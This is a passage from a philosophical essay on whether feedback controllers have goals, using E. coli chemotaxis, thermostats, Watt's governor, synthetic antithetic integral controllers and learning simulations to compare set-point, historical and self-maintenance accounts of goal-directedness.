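Powers uses this reasoning to test what a system controls. An investigator guesses a variable, works out how much a disturbance would change it if nothing opposed the change, and then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than predicted, the investigator looks for the action that opposes the disturbance and checks that this opposition fails when the system can no longer sense the variable. Unlike Lee and McShea's measure of persistence, the test can identify a system that is already at its goal.

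The test can show whether a thermostat's goal is 20 °C throughout the room or 20 °C at its sensor. Suppose a nearby lamp keeps the sensor three degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat lets the room cool to about 17 °C, which keeps the sensor at 20 °C. Its goal is therefore 20 °C at the sensor, and it keeps the rest of the room at 20 °C only when the two temperatures match.

After a dose of aspartate, *E. coli* restores its receptor activity but not the aspartate concentration. Tumbling frequency also recovers, so finding out which of the two is controlled requires a disturbance that changes one without the other. More CheZ would remove phosphate from CheY faster and reduce tumbling without changing receptor activity. In the simple model, CheR and CheB respond only to receptor activity, so they would not restore the tumbling frequency. Receptor activity is therefore the controlled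 variable in this loop.

But the test does not reveal how a controller works. Powers describes a bird with eyes fixed in its head that turns to follow a moving bug. The angle of the head matches the angle of the bug almost perfectly. This match follows from geometry, though an observer might take it for a law of the bird's nervous system. Any device that kept the bug's image in the same place on the retina would produce the same match, whatever its internal mechanism. Similarly, a variable can pass the test whether or not the controller contains a reference signal.

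### Reaching a target by random turns

Powers also wrote a computer program based on *E. coli*, which he describes in *E-coli reorganization principle* (Powers, 2003). A dot moves across a screen at a constant speed, and the user has to bring it inside a circle. The only control is the space bar, which sends the dot in a new, random direction. The user learns to press the bar again immediately after a bad turn and to wait after a good one. Powers reports that users always reach the circle, on average at least half as fast as they would if they could steer.

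A short calculation shows that this speed is plausible. If the user keeps every direction within 90° of the circle and instantly rejects the others, the average speed of approach far from the circle is the dot's speed times the average cosine of the angles kept. That average is 2/π, so the dot approaches at 64 per cent of its speed. The idealized bacterium climbed at only a fifth of its swimming speed because it could not end a bad run at once.

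The program shows that a system can reach a target reliably by choosing only when to turn. It cannot show that a bacterium has a reference value, because a person supplies the goal and watches the distance. A programmer could replace the person with a rule that makes turns more frequent while the distance grows. The dot would still reach the circle, although the rule would contain no information about where the circle is.

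### Controllers without a reference signal

The set-point of the chemotaxis network is a ratio of rates, kR/(kR + kB), rather than a separate signal. This network is the best-studied controller in bacteria, and it has no goal if a goal has to be a reference signal.

The centrifugal governor, which James Watt fitted to steam engines in 1788, presents the same difficulty. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. In a simple governor whose arms meet at the axis, the balls settle at a vertical distance

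h = g/ω²

below the hinge, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ω is the speed of rotation in radians per second. At 60 turns a minute h is 24.8 centimetres, and at 63 it is 22.5. Suppose a heavy load needs the valve opening that goes with the lower position, and a light load needs the opening that goes with the higher one. The engine then runs at 60 turns a minute under the heavy load and at 63 under the light one. The height of the balls indicates how fast the engine is going, but nothing indicates how fast it ought to go.

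One reply is that an implicit set-point is enough. Powers's equations support this, since he defines q* as the value of the sensed quantity when nothing disturbs it, and assumes nothing about the system's insides. By this standard the governor and the bacterium both have goals. The problem is that a lake also has one if a steady stream feeds it and its outflow is proportional to its depth. The depth then obeys the same equation as the weight of Wirtshafter and Davis's rat, and returns to its old value after a storm.

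A defender can exclude the lake by adding a condition about energy. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* quotes one from MacKay, who wrote in 1964 that the input to a control system determines the form of the output without supplying all of its energy. The lake fails this condition because its own water supplies the pressure that drives the outflow. A governor meets it because the balls use a little of the engine's power to direct a much larger flow of steam. A bacterium also meets it, since its motors are powered by a flow of ions across the cell membrane and not by attractant molecules. With this condition, the broad version counts thermostats, governors, rats and bacteria as having goals, but not lakes or marbles. It also gives a goal to every regulated reaction in a cell that meets the condition.

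The stricter reply is that only a system with a reference signal has a goal. To apply it, we need to know what makes a reference separate, and the equation alone cannot tell us. With kR = 0.1 and kB = 0.2, the methylation equation is

dm/dt = 0.3(1/3 − a)

An electronic device that stored the number 1/3, subtracted the measured activity from it and multiplied the result by 0.3 would obey the same equation, but it would respond differently to a change in one of its parts. Changing the stored number to 1/2 moves the device's set-point and leaves the factor of 0.3 alone. Doubling kR also moves the cell's set-point to 1/2, but it raises the factor to 0.4, so the cell also corrects errors faster. Alon and colleagues saw both effects when they increased CheR in living bacteria. Unlike a thermostat's dial, no single enzyme in the model changes only the set-point.

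The strict version makes it easier to tell when a controller has failed. If a thermostat is set to 20 °C and the room stays at 15 °C in a hard frost, this counts as a failure because the stored value is still 20 °C. If a bacterium's receptors are running out of methylation sites, so that activity settles at 0.2 instead of 1/3, we could say either that the cell has failed to reach its set-point or that its set-point has moved. We can't choose between these descriptions by examining the loop alone. We would need something outside it, such as the cell's evolutionary history, to fix what the activity should be.

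The disadvantage of the strict version is that replacing a governor with an electronic speed controller would give an engine a goal it did not have before, even if the shaft turned exactly as it used to. Biologists would also have to leave open whether a rat has a goal for its weight until someone found the neural signal. The broad version better describes what these devices have in common, but it makes a goal little more than the value at which a controller settles. The strict version, however, explains how a system can have a goal it never reaches.

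### What a good controller must contain

Two theorems seem to imply that any successful controller contains a representation of something. If so, the bacterium may have a hidden reference value after all.

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970, with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The outcome depends on the state of the system and on what the regulator does. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, and the entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators always respond to a given state of the system in the same way.

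Suppose a house has two identical heaters and needs one of them in cold weather. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them keeps the house just as warm as one that always uses the left-hand heater, but the second is simpler. The second regulator's actions are a function of the weather, and the word "model" in Conant and Ashby's proof refers only to this function.

A model in this sense can be trivial. In a cave that stays at 12 °C all year, the simplest good regulator does nothing, whatever the weather, and still counts as a model. Critics, including the mathematician John Baez, have doubted that the proof supports the slogan. The theorem is even less useful for identifying a goal, because entropy measures only how much the outcomes vary. A heater that always kept a house at 45 °C would score as well as one that always kept it at 20 °C.

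Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle for linear systems in 1976. Under this principle, if a controller completely removes the error that a certain kind of disturbance causes, and still does so when the properties of the controlled system change slightly, it must use feedback from the error and contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

For a constant disturbance D the process is very simple:

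dD/dt = 0

The matching controller contains an integrator, a variable z that adds up the error:

dz/dt = error

Once the error is zero, z also stays constant, so it obeys the same equation as the disturbance and can hold the value that cancels it. Cancelling a disturbance that grows steadily requires two integrators, one feeding the other, and cancelling one that oscillates at a known frequency requires an oscillator of that frequency.

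In the methylation loop, the integrator is the methylation level. This level corresponds to the amount of attractant, because the added methyl groups cancel the attractant's effect. The set-point stays at 1/3 while methylation rises and falls, so the methylation level does not correspond to it. The principle therefore gives the bacterium a model, in a thin sense, of what disturbs it, but no representation of its goal.

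The principle also fits the bacterium's lasting error during a climb. A steady rise in attractant is a growing disturbance, which the loop's single integrator can't fully cancel. A second integrator would eventually return activity to 1/3 even during a long climb, but that would remove the signal the cell uses to steer. The governor has no integrator, so its speed shifts with the load.

In 2025, Manuel Baltieri and colleagues showed that an internal model of this kind can be interpreted as a special case of Bayesian filtering, in which a system updates its beliefs about something hidden as evidence arrives. The beliefs in their result only separate possible states from impossible ones, without assigning probabilities. On this reading, an observer could treat the methylation level as the cell's current estimate of its surroundings. The result shows that this interpretation can be consistent,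 but it does not settle whether a cell that fits it really has beliefs. The estimate would again be of the disturbance, not the goal.

### Whether "control" already assumes a goal

If controllers have goals by definition, the fact that *E. coli* is a controller is not evidence that it has a goal. Some recent philosophers of biology therefore define control without mentioning goals or set-points.

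Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Control Mechanisms*, define a control mechanism as one that measures something and, depending on the result, changes how another mechanism works. It acts on a part that can take different arrangements, such as a valve. In *E. coli*, the receptors measure attractant, and phosphorylated CheY acts on a protein called FliM at the base of each motor. On this account, the cell controls the motor. Bich and Bechtel explicitly reject Powers's idea that control consists in correcting a variable. By their definition, a street lamp that comes on at dusk contains a control mechanism, although it has no feedback or set-point. They introduce purpose separately, by asking which responses an organism needs in order to maintain itself.

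Winning argues that an explanation that mentions control can be purely mechanistic only if the control is closed-ended, meaning that a given input produces a fixed output. In open-ended control, the controller selects a response because it is the appropriate one. The enzyme fumarase, for example, takes part in respiration by reacting with fumaric acid. Saying that fumarase does whatever would best help respiration would not explain anything.

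Chemotaxis looks closed-ended by this standard. *E. coli* swims towards methylaspartate, which binds to its receptors, even though the cell cannot use the chemical as food.

Winning allows researchers to call a set-point a goal, but he holds that the word does not help explain how the system reaches it. The explanation needs only the variable's tendency to move towards that value. His argument applies equally to a thermostat with a stored reference. Its circuit subtracts a reading of 18 from a reference of 20 and switches on the heater, and an engineer can explain every step by describing the reference as a voltage.

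## The view that evolution or a designer supplies the goal

Suppose a thermostat is made with a faulty memory chip that stores 23 when the occupant enters 20. The thermostat then holds the room very accurately at 23 °C. If a goal is a stored reference value, this thermostat achieves its goal. But the occupant would call it broken, because its makers meant it to keep the room at the temperature entered.

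On the historical view, a set-point is a goal only if the system has that set-point because of its effects. An artefact meets this condition when its maker chose the set-point for those effects, and an organism meets it when natural selection favoured the set-point because of them.

The same idea applies to a bacterium whose receptors are running out of methylation sites, so that activity settles at 0.2 instead of 1/3. If its ancestors left more offspring because their activity returned to about 1/3, this cell is falling short. The verdict may differ for serine, which slows growth at high concentrations. Neumann and colleagues suspect that selection favoured imprecise adaptation to it. If they are right, settling below 1/3 is a failure with aspartate but a success with serine, even if the same shortage of sites causes both.

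### Doing something because of its effect

Larry Wright gave the view a precise form in 1976. A behaviour occurs for the sake of a goal if it tends to bring the goal about and occurs because it tends to do so. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl fails the second condition, because gravity and the slope explain why it rolls, and the result does not. A heater meets both conditions because somebody wired it to come on in a cold room, and did so because a running heater warms the room. *E. coli* also meets them, because it tumbles less while attractant is increasing, and it does this because ancestors that did so reached more food and left more descendants.

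In Ruth Millikan's account, published in 1984, a thing's function depends on the history of what it was copied from. A cell's CheR enzymes have the function of adding methyl groups because earlier CheR enzymes did so and this helped the cells that made them reproduce. A defective copy that cannot add methyl groups still has this function, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. This is harder to explain if function depends on what a system does at present.

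Mayr's "program" account differs from these, although it is often grouped with them. He called a process goal-directed if a program controls it, and by "program" he meant coded or prearranged information that leads the process towards an end. In 1974 he wrote that a program's origin was irrelevant to this definition, and that evolution, learning or a human maker could supply one.

In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) doubt that genes direct behaviour in this way. Young sunflowers follow the sun from east to west, but they stop in a greenhouse with a fixed light. The genes are necessary for the machinery that bends the stem, but the light determines the direction. Similarly, the genes of *E. coli* specify enzymes whose rates happen to balance when a third of the receptor complexes are active, but no gene specifies that fraction or where food is.

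A history of selection or design is not enough to give something a goal. People make hammers because hammers drive nails, but a hammer does not pursue anything. Babcock and McShea argue that even its function depends on a larger system, which includes a person who intends to drive nails. A builder's ball level is a harder case, because its ball rolls to the lowest point of a curved tube and the manufacturer put it in the tube for that reason. By Wright's formula, the ball seems to have a goal, although it rolls exactly as a marble in a bowl does. A defender of the formula can exclude the ball by requiring a feedback loop as well as the right history. The history would then determine what the goal is, and the loop would explain how the system reaches it.

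### How selection moves a set-point

In the methylation model, any mutation that changes the amount or speed of CheR or CheB can change the set-point a*. Suppose a mutation reduces kR from 0.1 to 0.08 per second while kB stays at 0.2. The set-point falls from 0.33 to 0.08/0.28 = 0.29, and the cell tumbles a little less. If longer runs suit the cell's surroundings, so that cells with the mutation leave 1 per cent more offspring per generation, they will grow from one in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations. Selection will have moved the population's typical set-point without any process comparing 0.29 with a target.

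The useful range for a* is probably narrow. Rao and colleagues note that the flagellar motor is very sensitive to phosphorylated CheY, so a cell with a badly placed set-point would run or tumble almost all the time, however precisely it adapted. But selection more plausibly favoured a range than the same goal of exactly 1/3 for every cell, since genetically identical cells have different set-points and can still climb gradients.

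Selection can also produce taxis, or directed movement, without any set-point. Goldstein and Soyer (2008), in *Evolution of Taxis Responses in Virtual Bacteria*, simulated bacteria whose swimming depended on small biochemical pathways. Mutations altered the pathways, and bacteria that stayed nearer to favourable conditions had an advantage. The pathways that evolved most consistently did not adapt. They made a cell tumble more where there was more attractant, and keep tumbling frequently for as long as it stayed there. *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* notes that, in these simulations, pathways that even partly reproduced gradient climbing evolved only under special conditions and worked only for a limited range of background levels.

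Tumbling more in good places is the opposite of *E. coli*'s immediate response, but it can still gather cells, because a tumbling cell stays where it is. Suppose the tumble rate λ depends only on the local concentration and each tumble lasts τ seconds. Cells swimming in either direction turn back equally often, so in the long run the density of running cells, r, is the same everywhere. Tumbles begin at a rate λr and end at a rate equal to the density of tumbling cells divided by τ. These must balance, so the density of tumbling cells is λτr and the total is

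r(1 + λτ)

If λ is 1 per second in poor surroundings and 2 in rich ones, and a tumble lasts 0.1 seconds as in *E. coli*, the totals are 1.1r and 1.2r, so only 9 per cent more cells gather in the rich place. If a tumble lasts a whole second, the totals are 2r and 3r, so 50 per cent more cells gather there.

The calculation fits a later finding in *Evolution of response dynamics underlying bacterial chemotaxis* (Soyer and Goldstein, 2011) that a response proportional to the absolute level of attractant produces significant chemotaxis when cells are not very sensitive and spend a long time tumbling. Soyer and Goldstein also constructed a series of steps by which evolution could lead from this response to that of present-day *E. coli*.

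In the non-adapting swimmers, no internal activity returns to a fixed level while the stimulus lasts. Selection still favoured them because they gathered in favourable places, so on the historical view they can have gathering there as a goal. On this view, a cell can therefore have a goal without having a set-point, and any quantity it does hold steady may be only a means to something else.

### Adaptation under mutation

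Once adaptation has evolved, mutations may change the mechanism while preserving the result. Singhania and Tyson (2023), in *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation*, studied this in simulated networks of three proteins. One protein receives a signal, another produces the response, and the third can regulate both. Each protein can activate, inhibit or have no effect on each of the other two, which gives 3⁶ = 729 possible wirings.

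They scored a network by switching the signal on and calculating

Z = (largest change in the response)/(lasting change + 0.05)

A response that rises by 0.5 scores 0.5/0.06 = 8.3 if it then settles 0.01 away from its old value, but only 0.5/0.55 = 0.9 if it stays at its new value. Because activities lie between 0 and 1, no network can score more than 20. High-scoring networks produced the next generation, with small mutations that changed the strength of a connection and large ones that added or removed a connection or reversed its effect.

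The most successful designs contained an incoherent feed-forward loop, in which the signal raises the response by one path and, by a slower path, also raises an inhibitor of the response. The response rises, then falls back as the inhibitor builds up. This is adaptation without negative feedback, because no part measures the response and corrects it. All 28 wirings that scored above 6 in the first search contained such a loop.

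When Singhania and Tyson allowed large mutations, networks with the feed-forward loop kept it. Networks that relied on negative feedback tended to acquire the loop, and some could then lose their feedback. Almost all of those that began with the best feedback design ended with both mechanisms. Adding the feed-forward loop raised that design's scores by 52 per cent on average, whereas adding feedback to feed-forward networks helped much less.

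However, the equations put integral feedback at a disadvantage. Each protein's activity moves towards a target level that depends on its current inputs, so it gradually loses any record of past errors. Methylation in Barkai and Leibler's model does not fade like this. Singhania and Tyson acknowledge that their feedback networks do not need integral control to score well. Their result shows that near-perfect adaptation can survive a change of mechanism, but not that *E. coli*'s mechanism is unstable.

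On the historical view, a lineage could lose its feedback loop and keep its goal. If selection favoured a transient response to a new signal throughout, the loop and the mechanism that replaced it exist for the same reason. On a view that identifies goals with feedback, the goal would have vanished with the loop.

### The same regulation with different wiring

*Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, probably diverged from *E. coli* more than a billion years ago, but it also swims by runs and tumbles and adapts to attractants. Five chemotaxis proteins in one species correspond to five in the other, and the genes for CheR and CheB from either species work in the other.

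The proteins are connected differently in *B. subtilis* and *E. coli*. In *B. subtilis*, attractant activates CheA, and phosphorylated CheY makes the cell run. Both steps are reversed in *E. coli*, so attractant lengthens runs in both species. Unlike *E. coli*, *B. subtilis* still runs and tumbles without CheR or CheB, though it no longer adapts precisely.

Rao and colleagues built a model to explain the difference. In *E. coli*, the memory is the total number of methyl groups. In their model of *B. subtilis*, a methyl group at one site on the receptor raises activity and one at another site lowers it, so the memory is the difference in methylation between the two sites. After attractant arrives, methyl groups decrease at the activating site and increase at the inhibiting one until activity returns to its earlier level. In both models, the reactions that raise the memory and those that lower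 it cancel out at only one level of activity, whatever the concentration of attractant. Rao and colleagues compare this to running the same program on two kinds of computer.

The model of *B. subtilis* has two further feedback loops, through CheY and a protein called CheV, which keep the modeled resting level of phosphorylated CheY nearly constant even when the amounts of CheR and CheB vary. The resting level in *E. coli* has no such protection. Rao and colleagues suspect that CheY's feedback is a relic of an early pathway that had no methylation. In their simulations, this feedback alone can produce precise adaptation, but only with well-chosen reaction rates. Methylation may have spread later because it made adaptation robust and extended the range of concentrations that cells could sense.

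If the wiring changed over a billion years while the regulation stayed the same, selection for what the regulation achieves is a good explanation. Experiments on living cells show that the wiring differs and the behaviour is similar, but it remains a hypothesis that both species use the same form of integral feedback. Rao and colleagues inferred several of the connections in *B. subtilis* from mutants, without direct confirmation, and they explicitly considered robustness when developing their model. They were therefore likely to find the same control strategy in both species.

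### Set-points that engineers choose

Engineers can put a set-point on a dial, in a computer program or in the rates of chemical reactions. *Rapid prototyping and design of cybergenetic single-cell controllers* describes the Cyberloop, a method that uses a program to control a living cell. A microscope measures a fluorescent protein in the cell, and a computer uses the reading to update its simulation of a controller molecule, which adds up the error and does not exist in the cell. At regular intervals the computer shines light on the cell in proportion to the number of simulated molecules, and the light changes what the cell produces. The researchers gave the controller a different set-point in each of three runs.

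Other engineers build the whole controller from molecules. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed a design with two controller molecules that bind and inactivate each other. Let z₁ and z₂ be the amounts of the two, and x the amount of the protein to be controlled. The cell makes the first molecule at a constant rate μ and the second at a rate proportional to x, with a constant θ. They inactivate each other at a rate η·z₁·z₂:

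dz₁/dt = μ − η·z₁·z₂

dz₂/dt = θx − η·z₁·z₂

The free molecules of the first kind promote production of x. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the binding term:

d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx = θ(μ/θ − x)

The difference z₁ − z₂ therefore adds up the error, as methylation does in *E. coli*, and it stops changing only when x equals the set-point μ/θ, a ratio of two rates that the designer chose. With μ at 6 molecules per minute and θ at 0.02 per minute, x settles at 300 molecules. If something begins to destroy x twice as fast, x falls below 300, the cell makes fewer molecules of the second kind, and more of the first kind stay free. Production of x then increases until x returns to 300.

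This controller has something close to a separate reference signal. Doubling μ moves the set-point to 600 without changing θ, the factor that multiplies the error, whereas changing CheR or CheB in the simple model of *E. coli* alters both the set-point and the corresponding factor. The constant supply of the first molecule represents the desired amount, the supply of the second represents the measured amount, and their binding subtracts one from the other.

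Stephanie Aoki and colleagues built the design in living *E. coli* in 2019. Banderas, Le Bec and colleagues explain in *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* (2020) that the two molecules come from *B. subtilis*. The protein SigW switches on genes, including the one for the fluorescent output, and RsiW binds to SigW and inactivates it. An experimenter can choose the set-point from outside the cell by adding one chemical that adjusts the production of SigW and another that adjusts the production of RsiW. Briat and colleagues had already thanked the biologist Adam Arkin for pointing out that their abstract reactions resembled the binding of such natural pairs.

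Growth makes the integration imperfect. A cell that doubles in volume every 30 minutes dilutes its contents by about 2.3 per cent a minute, which removes part of the stored difference between z₁ and z₂. If γ is the dilution rate, the controlled protein settles at

x = μ/θ − γ(z₁ − z₂)/θ

With an excess of 60 free molecules of the first kind, x settles at 300 − 0.023 × 60/0.02, or about 231. Making μ and θ ten times larger keeps the intended value at 300 and reduces the error to under ten molecules, but the cell must produce far more of both controller molecules. On the historical view, the cell that settles at 231 has failed to reach its goal because its designer wanted 300, a judgement that is not part of the equation for the settled level.

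In *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation in a synthetic biomolecular integral controller* (2019), Agrawal, Marshall and colleagues made a controller that works outside cells. Later projects used inteins, protein segments that cut themselves out of a larger protein, or the gene-targeting system CRISPR in mammalian cells. The January 2025 paper *Feed-forward loop improves the transient dynamics of an antithetic biological controller* adds a feed-forward path to the antithetic design. According to *A cybergenetic framework for engineering intein-mediated integral feedback control systems*, a controller achieves robust perfect adaptation if it brings a variable to "a prescribed level" despite constant disturbances. The designer of an engineered cell prescribes that level, but nobody prescribed the level of receptor activity in *E. coli*.

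### A rewarded outcome and a learned strategy

Within a single lifetime, learning can also produce a behaviour because of the effects that behaviour has. Two simulations from 2025 differ in how much of the behaviour their designers specified.

In *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025) placed a simulated particle near a circular target. The particle alternates between swimming and drifting, and each switch gives it a new random direction. It can detect the target only while drifting. At every step, its probability of switching depends on its situation. It receives a reward of 1 for finding the target and nothing otherwise.

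For each situation, the program stores one weight for switching and one for continuing. The probability of switching is the weight for switching divided by the sum of the two weights. If the weights are 1 for switching and 99 for continuing, the particle switches 1 per cent of the time. If a reward adds 10 to the weight for switching, the probability rises to 11/110, or 10 per cent. In a successful search, the reward arrives only after many steps, so the program also keeps a fading record of recent choices and strengthens them all when the particle finds the target.

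Particles that sensed only their distance from the target improved their success rate from about 0.6 per cent to about 20 per cent after a million attempts. Particles that could also tell whether their last step had brought them closer succeeded in about 94 per cent of searches after half a million attempts. Although no reward depended on the length of a run, they had learned to keep swimming while they were getting closer and to stop sooner when they were not, which is essentially *E. coli*'s strategy.

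Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee (2025), in *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning*, specified much more. Their simulated swimmer moves along a line and can either continue or reverse. If the attractant rose between its two most recent readings, continuing carries a penalty of 0 and reversing a penalty of 1. If it fell, the penalties are swapped. The penalties therefore already contain the strategy that the swimmer learns.

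Pramanik and colleagues judged the swimmers by a different standard, which included how much attractant surrounded them after a long time. A swimmer that started near the lower of two peaks often failed to favour the higher one, and succeeded only when its learning rate and its frequency of random actions lay within certain ranges. A swimmer could therefore follow the costs well and still do poorly by the researchers' standard. If its designers supply its goal, we have to ask whether they did so when they wrote the costs or when they decided what counted as good performance.

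In Tovazzi and colleagues' simulation, learning meets Wright's condition although nobody designed the strategy. The trained particle extends its runs toward the target because earlier runs like these led there. But the researchers chose the target, the reward and what the particle could sense, and particles that could not detect progress never did nearly as well. In an animal, natural selection might supply the equivalent of the reward, and learning the means of obtaining it, so the goal of a single behaviour could come from both the species' evolution and the animal's own learning.

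### Controllers with no history

Suppose a strip of two bonded metals falls from a scrap heap in a shed and lands across the broken cable of an electric heater. The strip bends and completes the circuit when the shed cools, then straightens and breaks the circuit when the shed warms, which keeps the temperature between 19 and 21 °C. The strip and heater do what a thermostat does, but nobody arranged them for that purpose and no selection process favoured the arrangement.

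On the historical view, the arrangement has no goal. A defender can compare it to a footprint-shaped pattern that the wind happens to make in sand. However exact the pattern, it is not a footprint, because no foot made it. But "footprint" plainly refers to a cause, while it is not obvious that "goal" does. An engineer could use the same equations to predict, equally well, how each device would respond to an open window.

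Suppose a passer-by finds the shed pleasantly warm and decides to leave the strip in place. If a user's intention is enough to give a device a goal, the strip acquires one at that moment, though nothing in it has changed. This is less strange when we consider failure, because corrosion that would only have made the shed cold a day earlier is a breakdown once someone relies on the strip.

In the biological version, molecules come together by chance into an exact copy of an *E. coli* cell, which therefore has no ancestors. Philosophers know this kind of case from Donald Davidson's 1987 story, in which lightning turns a dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The chance-formed cell would climb an aspartate gradient as well as any other *E. coli*, but on the historical view it would have no goal. If chemists made a cell's chromosome by copying the sequence of a living bacterium, that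 cell would not be an example, because the copying would preserve the connection with earlier selection.

Babcock and McShea describe a related problem in Aristotle. He thought that a father's semen passes on a form that directs an animal's growth towards its mature state. But he also believed that some shellfish arise from earth and water under the right heat, with no parent to pass on a form. One interpretation treats these births as accidents that reach the same end as a directed process, as when a person shopping for milk happens to meet a friend who repays a debt. This is less convincing if a whole species regularly arises this way. Babcock and McShea prefer to say that the surroundings direct the process. The accidental bacterium is not a problem for their theory, because the same gradient guides it and its ordinary twin.

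Millikan answers that functions are a kind of thing whose nature we discover, and that our first reactions to imaginary cases need not reveal it. People could recognize water before they knew it was H₂O, and a liquid that merely looked like water would not be water. This also answers a common objection about William Harvey, who worked out in the seventeenth century that the heart pumps blood around the body, long before anyone knew of natural selection. Harvey could identify the function without knowing what made it one. However, biologists do not agree that selection explains what goals are, which weakens the comparison with water.

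The accidental cell's descendants raise the question of when a goal appears. At first they are all identical, so there is no variation for selection to act on. Eventually a mutation disables CheY in one cell, and that cell's descendants reach less food and die out. From then on, the surviving cells have working CheY partly because of what it does. On the historical view, they now have a goal, although they swim exactly as their ancestors did. The same must have happened when chemotaxis first evolved. A defender of the view can accept this and add that the change was gradual, but someone watching the cells swim would not have noticed it.

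### Evolved circuits with new users

In *Redesigning a Bacterium Control System* (2011), Richard Murray proposed inserting a control circuit into a bacterium so that it would carry a drug to a precise place in the body. Banderas and colleagues describe a step in this direction, in which engineers altered bacteria so that a chosen signal controls production of CheZ and therefore how often the cells tumble. The bacteria followed gradients of the signal and could seek out pathogens, although the signal never bound to the receptors that natural attractants use.

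These bacteria have two histories. Natural selection shaped the motors, CheY and CheZ in ancestors that swam towards food, and engineers connected CheZ to a new signal because they wanted to find pathogens. The historical view can trace each part to its own history, but it has no rule for choosing one goal for the whole bacterium. Similarly, the SigW and RsiW pair helps *B. subtilis* respond to damage to its outer layers, but in Aoki and colleagues' controller it holds a fluorescent protein at a level useful only to the experimenters.

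Design and selection can supply conflicting goals. Banderas and colleagues cite bacteria engineered to burst inside tumours and release a treatment, which shrank tumours in mice. Bursting serves the engineers' purpose but stops the cell from reproducing. A mutant that failed to burst would be defective by the engineers' standard, yet selection would favour it, and its descendants could take over the population. After enough generations, not bursting would itself be an effect that selection had favoured.

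### Whose goal an origin supplies

A thermostat's goal comes from people who want a warm room, so it is natural to say that the goal is theirs and the thermostat serves it. The same is true of the drug-carrying bacterium. Natural selection wants nothing, so an evolved goal has no comparable owner. One could conclude that the goal must belong to the bacterium. Another consistent view is that selection explains why bacteria swim as they do, and that there is no goal for anyone to own.

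Babcock and McShea's account of selection sharpens this difficulty. They treat a species' surroundings, including its food, predators and climate, as an external structure that guides the species over many generations. They quote the biologist Leigh Van Valen's statement that "evolution is the control of development by ecology". A chemical gradient guides a single cell over seconds, while the surroundings guide its lineage by determining which cells leave descendants. If both processes are directed, the first directs a cell and the second a lineage. The change in a population's typical set-point from 0.33 to 0.29 was a change in the lineage, and no individual cell moved towards 0.29.

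Selection and design explain well why a controller exists and why it has its particular set-point. They also provide a standard for judging whether it has failed, which the equations of the loop do not. But they explain its present behaviour only indirectly, through the mechanism they produced. If the accidental bacterium and its ordinary twin receive the same dose of aspartate, the same shortage of active receptors will cause CheR to add the same number of methyl groups in each.

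## The view that only self-maintaining systems have goals

On the view that only self-maintaining systems have goals, an *E. coli* cell can have goals because some states are good or bad for the cell itself, since its existence depends on them. Its proteins would break down and its membrane would fail if it did not keep rebuilding them, and it needs food to do that. A thermostat cannot have goals on this view, because its existence does not depend on the room's temperature. If it lets the room cool to 5 °C, the occupants suffer but the thermostat stays intact. The cell's history does not matter, so an *E. coli* cell that formed by chance, with no ancestors, could also have goals because it would need food for the same reason.

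The view also gives a standard for failure. A cell that stops taking up sugar fails by a standard that follows from its own needs, while the thermostat with the faulty memory chip fails only by the occupant's standard. Defenders of the view call standards like the cell's "norms", though the cell does not have to know them.

A bacterium can survive without some of the things it does. Mutants without CheY cannot steer, but they still grow and divide in a laboratory flask where food is everywhere. A cell needs to steer only where food is patchy, whereas it must always feed and repair itself.

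### What self-maintenance requires

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for an agent. It must be an individual whose own activity distinguishes it from its surroundings. Its interaction with those surroundings must be asymmetrical, meaning that it is a source of activity and not only a recipient of outside influences. It must also regulate this activity according to norms. *E. coli* builds its own boundary, powers its own motors and changes its swimming as conditions change. A thermostat regulates temperature, but an engineer decides whether the heater counts as part of it, and the occupant chooses the target temperature.

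Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as an autonomous organization that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to sustain itself. This definition does not mention life, and they conclude that even very simple protocells, which are cell-like chemical systems, are genuine agents.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio's organizational account explains what makes such an organization autonomous in terms of constraints, which are structures that channel a process without being used up by it, as a pipe channels water. In a cell, enzymes channel the reactions that make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. Moreno and Mossio call this mutual dependence "closure", although food and energy still flow through the cell. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that such an organization has an intrinsic purpose because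 the effects of its activity help determine whether it can continue to exist.

On this view, a part's function is what it currently contributes to the system's self-maintenance. If adding methyl groups to its receptors helps to maintain a cell that formed by chance, then CheR, the enzyme that adds them, has that function from the start.

### Goals as transient attractors

Self-maintenance is too general a goal to explain what an organism is doing at a particular moment. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, describe more specific goals as attractors, which are states that a system tends towards from a range of starting points. They do not count every attractor as a goal. If they did, the ultimate goal of every organism would be to die, and no system could fail, because its goal would be whatever state it ended up in.

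A goal also stops attracting the agent once it is achieved. After having a drink, someone who wanted one turns to something else. Goals are therefore transient attractors, and the agent's activity reshapes them. Barandiaran and Rama compare this to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which sags under the ball, changing the slopes the ball will meet next.

On this view, each goal is nested inside others. A guest at a party looks for a glass in order to have a drink, and has the drink partly in order to feel at ease. Behaviour is goal-directed only if it begins in relation to a goal, the agent can compensate for disturbances or find another route, and the outcome affects what the agent does next. After a failure, the agent adjusts its method, tries a different one or turns to another goal. A washing machine stuck in one programme repeats it without doing any of this.

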